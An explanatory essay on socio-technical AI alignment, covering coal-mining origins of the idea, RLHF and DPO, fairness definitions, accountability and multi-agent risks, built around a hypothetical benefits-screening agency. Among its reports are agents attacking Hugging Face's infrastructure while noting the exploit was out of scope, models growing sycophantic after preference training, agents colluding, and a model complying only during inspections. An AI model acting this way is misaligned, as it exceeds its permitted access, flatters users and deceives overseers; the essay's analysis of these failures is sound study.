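# Socio-Technical AI Alignment: Accountability, Fairness and Privacy as Design Constraints

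## What socio-technical alignment means

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as specified people intend or as a specified standard requires. Much of that work concerns the model's data, training and testing before release. Socio-technical alignment is a broader approach that treats alignment as a property of a whole socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, rules, incentives and organisations that determine what it does in use.

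A hypothetical case shows how the two views differ. A government agency buys a model to screen benefit claims for overpayment. The specification tells the developer to flag every claim that is at least 80 per cent likely to contain an error, and the model does so. Of the first 1,000 claims it flags, 850 contain an error. Agency staff stop payment on all 1,000. The 150 claimants whose claims were correct receive a letter that gives no reasons and no address for an appeal. Because no complaint reaches the agency, nobody there learns which flags were wrong.

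The model is aligned with the agency's specification, but not with a law that entitles those 150 people to their money or with anything the claimants would have asked for. A more accurate model would reduce that number, though probably not to zero. An appeals office would get the payments restored without changing the model.

### From coal mining to AI

The term "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949 Eric Trist and other researchers at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for social research, were looking for cheap ways to raise industrial output. The newly nationalised mines were adding machinery, but productivity was not rising as fast. Miners were leaving, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent, as Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981).

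Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published their explanation in 1951 as "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had run the whole cycle of work themselves. Longwall mining used machines along a much longer coal face, and managers divided the work into single-task jobs under close supervision. The *Sociotechnical Systems* episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations says the paper is about a technological change that broke up the social structure of the work.

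The researchers also knew of a counter-example at the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, where miners had returned to self-managing groups while using newer equipment. Absenteeism was low, accidents were few and output was high. The coal industry's regional board stopped the research and objected to any mention of Haighmoor in the 1951 paper. It argued that such groups could never work a longwall face.

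Later measurements contradicted the board. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men rotated between tasks and divided a single pay note equally. The first face produced 78 per cent of its estimated potential, even after adjusting for its poorer haulage, and the second produced 95 per cent. Absence was 20.0 per cent of shifts on the first face and 8.2 per cent on the second. The researchers caution that one pair of faces can establish the direction of the effect but not its size.

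The way the divided coal face lost output bears directly on the benefits case. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who moved the conveyor after them. Each group did what its own pay rewarded, and a quarter of all working time at the face went on extra work that one group had made for another.

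In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf tell the coal story with a mine owner who is struggling with new machines and turns to the institute as a client. But in Trist's own account, the Haighmoor miners themselves proposed working in groups, the researchers heard of it through Bamforth, and the people in charge did not want it known.

These studies led to the principle of joint optimisation, which holds that designers should choose the technology and the organisation of work together, because the best choice for either one alone makes the whole perform worse. Trist credits the phrase to his colleague Fred Emery, who coined it in connection with Norwegian workplace experiments in the 1960s; before that the group had spoken of a "best match". Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, takes the principle to mean that technical and human needs should get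 equal weight wherever possible, and adds that the employees affected should say what those human needs are. She also lists a design rule from Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, that the group which experiences a problem should be able to correct it. In the benefits agency, that might mean giving a caseworker the power to cancel a wrong flag. The approach produced good local results, but they rarely lasted. Mumford records that most firms dropped it in the 1980s and 1990s in favour of lean production and cost cutting.

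In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI using the example of dividing a cake. Two AI agents each want as much cake as possible, while their user wants equal shares. Without a rule, whichever agent cuts the cake takes all of it. If the cutter must choose second, it does best by cutting the cake in half. The rule changes the outcome without any change to the agents' training. The example assumes that somebody can impose the rule and that the agents cannot get around it, which may be most of the difficulty with real systems.

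The word has since lost precision. Chen and Metcalf complain that policy documents often leave it undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss whatever they consider outside an engineer's job. They argue that socio-technical analysis complements technical analysis but cannot replace it, so the technical half needs describing too.

### How developers align a language model

A language model begins by learning to predict text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard steps that turn it into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate good example answers. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three parts.

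The first part is collecting preference data, which shows which of two answers a person preferred. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A human labeller marks the first as better.

Next, developers use many such records to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from older research on how people choose between options, connects scores to choices:

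P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

The formula gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is judging. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers firmly prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B just as firmly. The reward model learns to score A about 0.4 points higher than B, and it does not record who the 40 per cent were. The choice of labellers therefore matters a good deal, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrowness of the labeller group as a limitation of the method.

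In the last part, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is the penalty per unit of drift. The textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains that the penalty is necessary because the reward model's scores become unreliable far from the starting model, and the language model can learn tricks that score well but serve the user badly.

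In the exact solution given by Zeng and colleagues, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and one scores a point higher, the trained model will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent at β = 0.1. When β is low, the trained model therefore follows the reward model almost completely, including its errors.

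Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), adjusts the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It measures changes in probability against the starting model, so the formula already includes the drift penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

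These methods are fairly new: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cites work from 2017 for learning from human comparisons and from 2022 for the full sequence in instruction-following models. Practice has already changed, and developers sometimes rely less on human judges. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3, a family of openly published models whose developers used imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For 125,000 of the DPO pairs, the developers took the "preferred" answer from a large model and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model. After the DPO stage, the seven-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled. It is hard to identify whose intentions such pairs record, and it seems unlikely that any of those people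 wanted more flattery.

### Accountability, fairness and privacy

Better training could change which claims the agency's model flags. But the agency itself has to give the people flagged a hearing, as part of its accountability to them.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. Most of the definitions the paper surveys, however, describe a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A description of any particular case must therefore state who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequences. For example, the benefits agency might answer to a tribunal for each payment it stops, and the tribunal might order it to repay.

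Cranefield and Oren adopt a division of the accountability process into information, debate and judgment. An agency that publishes its error figures but faces no questions has completed only the information phase. Judgment can lead to punishment, but it can also lead to redress, compensation or a change of procedure that prevents a repetition. Cranefield and Oren are mainly interested in whether software agents could take part in such exchanges themselves, but in the benefits case it is enough that people and organisations do.

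Fairness, in the sense most relevant to AI systems, means that a protected attribute such as sex, race or disability should not determine how a system treats a person. Engineers often test for it through group fairness, which requires some measured rate to be nearly equal across groups. For the agency, that rate could be the share of honest claimants whom the model wrongly flags, but engineers can choose from several rates with different formal definitions.

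Privacy concerns what a system reveals about the people whose data went into it. A claimant whose medical file helped train the screening model has an interest in preventing anyone from recovering that file from the model's answers. The most precise version of this protection is differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data can change a computation's output probabilities only by a bounded amount.

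### Constraints and objectives

A designer can treat any of these demands as an objective to trade off against other goals, or as a constraint the system must meet whatever else it optimises. Suppose the agency is choosing between three screening models and knows each model's accuracy and the gap, in percentage points, between its error rates for disabled claimants and for everyone else.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error gap (points) | Accuracy minus gap |
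|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 9 | 85 |
| B | 91 | 4 | 87 |
| C | 87 | 1 | 86 |

If the agency treats a small gap as an objective and gives each point of gap the same weight as a point of accuracy, it picks B. If it instead sets a constraint that the gap may not exceed five points, it rules out A and picks B, the more accurate of the remaining two. The constraint lowers accuracy by three points because it rules out A.

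Now the developer of A raises its accuracy to 97 per cent and leaves the gap at nine points. A's combined score rises to 88, and the agency that treats fairness as an objective switches to A. The extra accuracy outweighs the gap in the combined score, but disabled claimants are no better off relative to others than they were under the old A. Under the constraint, A stays excluded, and the performance the agency gives up doubles to six points. The agency could get the same result from the objective by giving the gap a heavier weight, but it would have to revisit that weight every time the models changed. A constraint, however, risks excluding every model. If the agency tightened the limit to half a point, none would pass, and it would have to screen claims some other way.

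The drift penalty in RLHF is an objective in this sense, because a high enough reward can outweigh any finite amount of drift. A fairness term that developers add to the reward works the same way. But a right of appeal is naturally a constraint, and the agency cannot satisfy it by choosing among A, B and C.

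## The arguments that alignment needs institutions as well as engineering

The benefits agency needed an appeals office, which no choice of model could provide. Advocates of the socio-technical approach think this is typical of AI systems that affect people's lives. Their arguments concern what designers leave out of a problem, whom a system serves, who profits from deploying it, and what happens when many systems interact. Critics reply that getting an AI system to do what its operator intends is a separate technical problem, which engineers would have to solve under any institutions.

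### What designers leave out

Computer scientists learn early to practise abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit misleads people who try to build fair models. Their argument has three premises:

1. Fairness is a property of what happens to people, such as whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.
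2. What happens to them depends on the officials who use a model as well as on the model's output.
3. Researchers usually define and test fairness using only the model's inputs and outputs.

If all three are true, a researcher can guarantee that a model is fair without guaranteeing that anyone is treated fairly. Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that lead to this outcome.

The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. US courts use risk assessment tools to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing, and in most places a judge receives the score as a recommendation. A developer might promise that the tool will treat racial groups alike at certain thresholds, but judges follow some recommendations and ignore others. Suppose the tool recommends jail for 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants. If judges accept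 every recommendation for the Black defendants and overrule a third of those for the white defendants, 300 Black defendants and 200 white defendants go to jail. The court's decisions then have a racial disparity of ten percentage points, even though the tool's recommendations have none.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers value reusable code, and the same classification method can predict loan defaults, reoffending or poor performance at work. But the consequences of a mistake differ. A résumé screen that lets through a weak candidate wastes an interview, whereas a false prediction that a defendant will reoffend can keep someone in jail before trial. Selbst and colleagues also cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that engineers developed in France and that failed in West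 Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for its electricity.

The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social concept. In US law, firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a formula based only on outcomes cannot distinguish them. Under US employment regulators' "80 per cent" guideline, a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Researchers have turned this into a measure of fairness, but in law it is only the first step. The employer can then show that the test is necessary for the job, and the complainant can respond with an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

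A new tool can also change the behaviour of the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, drew on a questionnaire that asked defendants questions such as how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess how their answers will be used have a reason to lie, and a tool designed for honest answers will score them wrongly if they do. Judges who see a sentencing score every day may come to give less weight to rehabilitation, because the score measures the risk of reoffending and not rehabilitation.

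The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could presume release for anyone charged with a non-violent offence, and would need no risk scores for them. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to consider whether technology is needed before they consider the other traps.

The argument matters more where officials have more discretion. The benefits agency's staff stopped payment on every flagged claim, so any gap in wrongful flags between disabled claimants and others became an equal gap in wrongly stopped payments. A fairness guarantee for that model would have been valuable. It is less valuable where officials use more discretion, as judges do. Selbst and colleagues also concede that nobody can model a whole society. Their suggestion that designers include at least one social element, such as the judge, alongside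 the technical one is partly a request for better engineering.

*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence from a real procurement. It examines the tender documents for a system to match jobseekers to vacancies at the Dutch public employment service. The documents dealt carefully with security and personal data, but they set no standard for the quality of the recommendations, provided no route for jobseekers' complaints and did not mention anti-discrimination law. The service may already have had a complaints office, and nobody had yet built the system, so the case shows gaps in a specification, not harm to jobseekers. Any competent software engineer would also have objected to the missing quality standard.

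In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) extend the five traps to AI safety, the field concerned with catastrophic risks from highly capable systems. They credit safety researchers with widening the frame by asking whether a programmed objective matches what people intended. But they find that formal work in the field often assumes perfectly rational agents and treats ripple effects narrowly. In most technical research on automated vehicles, for example, researchers model the effects on traffic without asking whether such vehicles should become the dominant form of transport.

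Andrus and colleagues' example of solutionism is less convincing as a case for institutions, because here legislators left out something important. The consent requirement in the European Union's data protection law was vague, and large companies filled the gap with their own standards. The picture of AI safety is also somewhat dated, since the paper was written before chat assistants gave the field deployed products to study.

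### Whom the system serves

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. A company's owners may reward a manager for the wrong thing, or may be unable to see what the manager does. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this framework to AI and describes misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis is how well the system's formal goal captures what the principal wants. The information axis is how well the principal can observe and check the system. The principals axis is the number and variety of people with a stake in the system, who may want different things.

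LaCroix first observes that progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on the others. Engineers can improve a system's objective and build tools for inspecting the system, but neither determines whose interests should prevail when the principals disagree. Somebody has to decide that and revisit the decision as the system and its uses change. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a continuing problem of governance that technical design alone cannot solve.

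The benefits agency can illustrate a failure on the principals axis alone. Suppose the agency wants the 80 per cent threshold because reviewing claims by hand costs more than it saves, and auditors can trace every flag to the claimant's file and confirm that the model's probabilities are accurate. As far as the agency is concerned, the objective is right and the information is good. The 150 claimants with correct claims still lose their payments. Further tests of the model against the agency's goal would find nothing wrong, because the goal itself harms these claimants.

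The information axis can fail in several ways. The agency might be unable to judge a model's quality before buying it, which economists call adverse selection. It might be unable to see what the model relies on once the model is running, which is moral hazard. Or the agency might know that a flag was wrong, but the claimant cannot prove it to a tribunal. This is non-verifiability, and an institution could reduce it by giving the tribunal access to the agency's records.

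People whose interests an AI system's objective leaves out may end up worse off than if the system had never existed. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports this argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who bases it on a mathematical result he obtained with Simon Zhuang. The result concerns a person who cares about several independent things but can specify only some of them. Under mild assumptions, a system that keeps optimising the specified things will eventually sacrifice the rest, with arbitrarily bad results for the person. Hadfield-Menell extends this by supposing that each thing matters to a different person.

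The agency could open an appeals desk with 20 of its 100 weekly staff hours, then let software reallocate the hours to recover as much overpaid money as possible. The software would eventually close the desk, because each hour moved from appeals to checking claims would recover a little more. Some of the workshop audience doubted how well the formal result applies to real systems, where the things people care about may not be independent. In this example, a tribunal could create a dependence by fining the agency for each wrongly stopped payment and requiring it to subtract the fines from the money recovered. If the fines were large enough, the software would keep the desk open. This remedy would need both a tribunal with the power to fine and an engineer to put the fines into the software's objective.

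The axes interact. LaCroix's main example is predictive policing software, which is supposed to help reduce crime. Its formal goal is to predict where crime will occur, and it learns from arrest records, which reflect police activity more than crime. Extra patrols produce extra arrests, which lead the software to recommend more patrols. The residents of the patrolled areas have the least power to correct this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a study by Ensign and colleagues that found this loop can run out of control even if the police accurately record crime wherever they go.

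LaCroix also proposes a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied groups of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is at the easy end because it has a precise goal and few people with conflicting stakes in it. LaCroix presents the hypothesis as a structural claim, not a theorem, and supports it with examples rather than measurements. It seems plausible, and it limits the conclusion that alignment needs institutions as well as engineering, because engineers can do nearly all the work of aligning a system like AlphaFold.

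The framework is less persuasive where LaCroix says AI systems have no inherent values because people program their objectives. Developers train language models, and training can produce behaviour nobody specified, as when OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after a round of preference training. The engineering problem is therefore larger than the comparison with a badly chosen objective suggests.

### Who pays and who decides

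A developer that knew how to make a system safe might still choose not to. *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023), a short talk, gives an economic reason. Keeping people involved is expensive because colleagues may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system left to itself could go on in milliseconds. The developer bears the whole cost of this delay but receives only a tiny share of the benefit, since a lower risk of human extinction benefits everyone. Krueger concludes that developers will invest too little in this kind of safety, even if the technical problems are solvable.

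He gives the example of a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The owner's personal risk of death is one in a million, which many people would accept for far less money. Across about eight billion people, the same risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If many owners accept this risk, the chance of catastrophe grows with each new system.

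Krueger adds that partial success in alignment can make matters worse, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is not useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, which creates a very strong incentive to deploy it. Even complete success would not settle everything. Krueger asks what would happen if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter, or if only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter. The first case resembles AI that serves its users, which existing laws and norms might not cope with. The second resembles AI that serves its developer, which would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

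These are thought experiments, and the economic argument does not apply equally to every kind of safety. A company whose assistant deletes customers' files will lose customers, so it has good reason to fix the fault. That incentive fails when the harm falls on people who are not the company's customers, such as the benefits agency's claimants, since the developer sells to the agency.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, are also concerned with who sets the priorities. When they wrote it, the UK government had just put £100 million into an AI taskforce, and big AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argue that the technical agenda then taking shape could not answer critical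 questions about AI, and that only a socio-technical approach could limit AI's dangers. In Valenzuela and Harding's account of the workshop, Lazar adds that "safety" is a normative goal, and that setting it well requires an understanding of incentives and power as well as deep technical work. The cuts suggest that companies' priorities can differ from the public's, but they don't show that the technical research was inadequate on its own terms. The claim that only a socio-technical approach could work therefore needs support from the other arguments.

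Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives ordinary people a say in how a model behaves, but Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* that it leaves the important questions open. Developers commonly ask paid raters to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers at Anthropic, which helped popularise these criteria, wrote that they mostly let raters interpret the criteria as they saw fit. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues expect raters to favour the values they think their largely Western employers want, and point out that people with the equipment and time for such work do not represent humanity.

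The criteria also conflict. A refusal may be harmless but unhelpful, as when an assistant refuses to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, so training for apparent helpfulness can reduce honesty. Someone has to decide how much of one criterion to give up for another.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object that one set of instructions asks which of two answers is less harmful, which allows both to be harmful. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this problem. It uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to both does not change the choices it predicts. Preference data of this kind can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good enough. A design constraint needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable,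 which has to come from somewhere else, such as a law or a written rule.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude that technical work alone cannot align AI with human values, because values vary and societies keep renegotiating them. They want a larger role for law, policy and public deliberation, and they would replace large general-purpose models with smaller ones for limited purposes. Using smaller models fits LaCroix's hypothesis, but developers have gone in the opposite direction. The conclusion is easier to accept about values than about the training method, because human feedback can still make a model follow a rule well once somebody has chosen the rule.

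In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues say that formal methods for combining preferences cannot determine who has a say, how to measure preferences or how to combine them. When labellers disagree, a formula can adopt the majority view or produce a compromise, but it cannot show which side is right or whether the labellers were the right people to ask. Curtis and colleagues still think formal methods could make broad consultation practical within a wider system of governance.

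AI companies have tried to consult more widely. Valenzuela and Harding describe a Google DeepMind project that held focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States, and an Anthropic project in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a model. In both cases the resulting rules differed from the ones developers had used. But some audience members questioned whether the focus groups could confer legitimacy, since a company ran the study and its researchers turned the discussions into rules. Others worried that the Anthropic project would favour majority views because it kept only rules with enough agreement behind them. The projects show that a developer can change who has a say, but the company still decides whether to hold the consultation and whether to use the result.

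### When aligned systems interact

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, supposes that the earlier problems are solved and that a system meets a specification everyone accepts. His argument that this would still not be enough runs as follows:

1. Meeting a specification is a property of an individual AI system.
2. Deployed systems interact with one another, with people and with institutions.
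3. The results of those interactions can be harmful even if every system meets its specification.
4. Therefore aligning each system does not make the whole safe, and people have to manage the risks of the whole separately.

One of Großmann's examples is the flood of paperwork that AI makes possible. Filing hundreds of comments or applications used to take a lot of time or money, and public bodies relied on that without planning to. Suppose the benefits agency's new appeals office can handle 200 appeals a month. With AI assistants, appealing now takes almost no time or money, and 5,000 claimants ask for help with an appeal. Each assistant does what its user wants, and each appeal is honest. After one month, the office has a two-year backlog, and the people whose payments it should restore quickly are waiting with everyone else.

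This example shows that alignment with individual users need not produce a good result overall. The same was true of the separate groups of miners on the divided coal face. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with AI, and how badly, and Großmann cites several from 2026. Shen and colleagues built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The organisations achieved business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared, cooperative objective and let them communicate in private. Some agents pursued conflicting goals and the group did worse, although agents that talked about colluding did not always do so. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially change the group's decision.

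As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The ethical decline in Shen's organisations might therefore reflect faults in the models that only show up in groups, and better training could perhaps correct those faults. The experiments show that current safety training does not reliably carry over from one agent to many. This matters to anyone deploying such agents now, but it does not establish the general claim.

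Großmann argues that if the group is aligned as a whole, the problem reappears one level up, when the group meets other groups, customers and governments. Another approach is to give each agent a broader target that includes its effects on everyone. An assistant with such a target might notice the backlog and advise its user to wait, or to settle the matter by telephone.

Großmann challenges this kind of solution with three claims about targets. People disagree about what the target should be. Even if they agreed, nobody could foresee all the consequences of an action. He imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar one. The target also changes over time, partly because using AI changes what people want and accept. These are good reasons to doubt that developers could write a complete target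 in advance. They are equally good reasons to doubt that legislatures could write a complete set of laws, and legislatures deal with this by amending the laws they have. Großmann similarly proposes monitoring the effects of AI after deployment, keeping those responsible identifiable, and having developers and institutions respond together when something goes wrong.

### The case for a separate technical problem

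In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Researchers call this intent alignment. It does not require that the system succeed or that what the operator wants be good. An assistant that misunderstands a request and books the wrong flight is incompetent, but it may still be aligned with the person who asked.

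Defining alignment narrowly, as making a model do what its developer intends, is attractive because engineers can work on that problem without first settling whose values should prevail. Suppose that a country has excellent courts, a fair electoral system and a well-funded AI regulator, and that the regulator orders the benefits agency's developer to stop its model from using disability as a ground for suspicion. If the developer cannot reliably control the model, the order may have no effect, or the model may comply only during inspections. More public deliberation would not help, and the same technical problem would arise under a worse government or with no regulator at all. Any institution that governs AI by giving orders to developers therefore depends on engineers solving it.

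A failure of this kind occurred recently when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Großmann quotes from an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. One agent noted that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then argued for continuing, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. OpenAI had not intended the attack, Hugging Face certainly did not want it, and the agent itself had written that it was out of bounds, so there was no difficult conflict of values. The remark about peers suggests that interaction between agents played a part, which gives Großmann's argument some support too.

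Some institutional remedies do not depend on intent alignment. A tribunal can order the agency to repay a claimant without changing the model, and a legislature can forbid the agency to use one. But these remedies work only while people can notice a mistake in time and reverse it. That gets harder as systems act faster and with less supervision, which makes intent alignment more important to the institutions too.

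Critics of the socio-technical approach can also object that it makes alignment too broad to test. If every bad outcome counts as misalignment, no result could show that a system was aligned and the harm had another cause. Großmann gives the same warning, though he has doubts about alignment himself. He imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and that its makers were delighted. If Transformers later caused serious harm, the system would be misaligned in retrospect under a definition based on outcomes, and it is unclear how many years one would have to wait to judge it. Großmann recommends judging an action by what people could have known at the time, as negligence law does.

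This objection is right about some uses of the word, but a claim of socio-technical alignment can be tested if the standard is fixed beforehand. The law entitled the 150 claimants to their money before the agency bought its model, so anyone could have checked whether the agency, its staff and its software together complied with that law. Intent alignment also needs a standard fixed beforehand, because nobody can observe an intention directly, and after an accident almost any operator can say that the result was not intended. Unless the operator has recorded the intention in advance, a claim of intent alignment is as hard to test as a claim about all of society.

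The narrow definition also allows an aligned system to serve a bad operator, because it only requires the system to do what its operator intends. Großmann mentions work by Ball and Hackemann arguing that alignment methods can be used for censorship and manipulation. If the technical problem were solved first and institutions left until later, whoever controlled the systems in the meantime would gain the most. This is essentially Krueger's worry about developer alignment. It is a strong reason not to postpone the institutional work, though the technical work remains just as necessary.

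As Großmann describes their 2025 paper, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people hold different values and suggest aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but he replies that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

That reply is correct, but the move may still be worthwhile. People who disagree about a verdict can often agree that both sides should have a hearing, and losing parties usually accept election results they dislike. Courts and legislatures also have long experience with rules of procedure, whereas nobody has experience writing down the values of humanity. Deciding who takes part remains difficult, because a process cannot fairly choose its own participants before it has any. This problem came up at the workshop, where one audience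 question about the focus groups was whether the white working class should have been included as a category. A fair process is itself an institution, which somebody has to run and others have to be able to challenge. Its members would also need technical advice, since mathematicians have proved that some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, and no vote can make a model satisfy them all.

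## Mathematical limits on satisfying several requirements at once

The best-known conflict between definitions of group fairness arises when the thing a model predicts is more common in one group than in another.

Suppose the benefits agency tests a new screening model on 1,000 disabled claimants and 1,000 other claimants. Half of the disabled claimants' claims contain an error, perhaps because these claimants have more forms to fill in. A fifth of the other claimants' claims contain one. Statisticians call these shares base rates.

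### Three definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort them into three basic kinds in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(flag | disabled) = P(flag | other)

The left side is the probability that the model flags a claim, given that the claimant is disabled. The definition does not depend on which claims contain errors, so even a model that made no mistakes would fail it here, because it would flag 500 disabled claimants and 200 others. To flag 350 in each group, the model would have to miss at least 150 errors among the disabled claimants and wrongly flag at least 150 of the others. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) lists this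 as a known flaw of the definition.

Equalised odds avoids the flaw by comparing only people whose claims are alike:

P(flag | error, disabled) = P(flag | error, other)

P(flag | no error, disabled) = P(flag | no error, other)

Equalized odds requires the model to catch the same share of incorrect claims in both groups and to wrongly flag the same share of correct ones. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and point out that a perfect model always satisfies it.

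Calibration applies to models that give each claim a score, meaning an estimated probability of error. For every score s, it requires:

P(error | score s, disabled) = P(error | score s, other) = s

Calibration requires that 70 per cent of the claims that score 0.7 contain an error in each group. Without it, a caseworker would have a reason to treat a disabled claimant differently from a non-disabled claimant with the same score. For a model that only decides whether to flag a claim, the closest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires flags to be right equally often in both groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that ordinary training tends to produce calibration on its own, as long as the model can tell the groups apart.

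### Equal error rates against equally reliable flags

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that predictive parity and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ. Let b be a group's base rate, c the share of errors the model catches, and v the share of its flags that are right. In a group of N people, the model catches bcN errors. Since these make up a share v of all its flags, it must also produce bcN(1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing by the number of correct claims, (1 − b)N, gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct claims that the model flags:

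false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × c

If a model catches the same share of errors in two groups and its flags are right equally often in both, but errors are more common in one group, the false-positive rates have to differ. Suppose the agency's model catches 80 per cent of errors in each group, and 80 per cent of its flags in each group are right. The group where errors are more common will then have the higher false-positive rate.

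| | Disabled claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 160 |
| Total flags | 500 | 200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A disabled claimant with a correct claim is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as another claimant with a correct claim. The agency could lower the disabled claimants' false-positive rate to 5 per cent and keep 80 per cent of their flags correct, but the formula then gives c = 0.2, so the model would miss 400 of their 500 errors. Or it could equalise the rates by letting the other group's rise to 20 per cent, which would still catch 80 per cent of errors in both groups but would not reduce wrongful flags on disabled claimants. Only half the flags on other claimants would then be correct, and 120 more of them with correct claims would be flagged.

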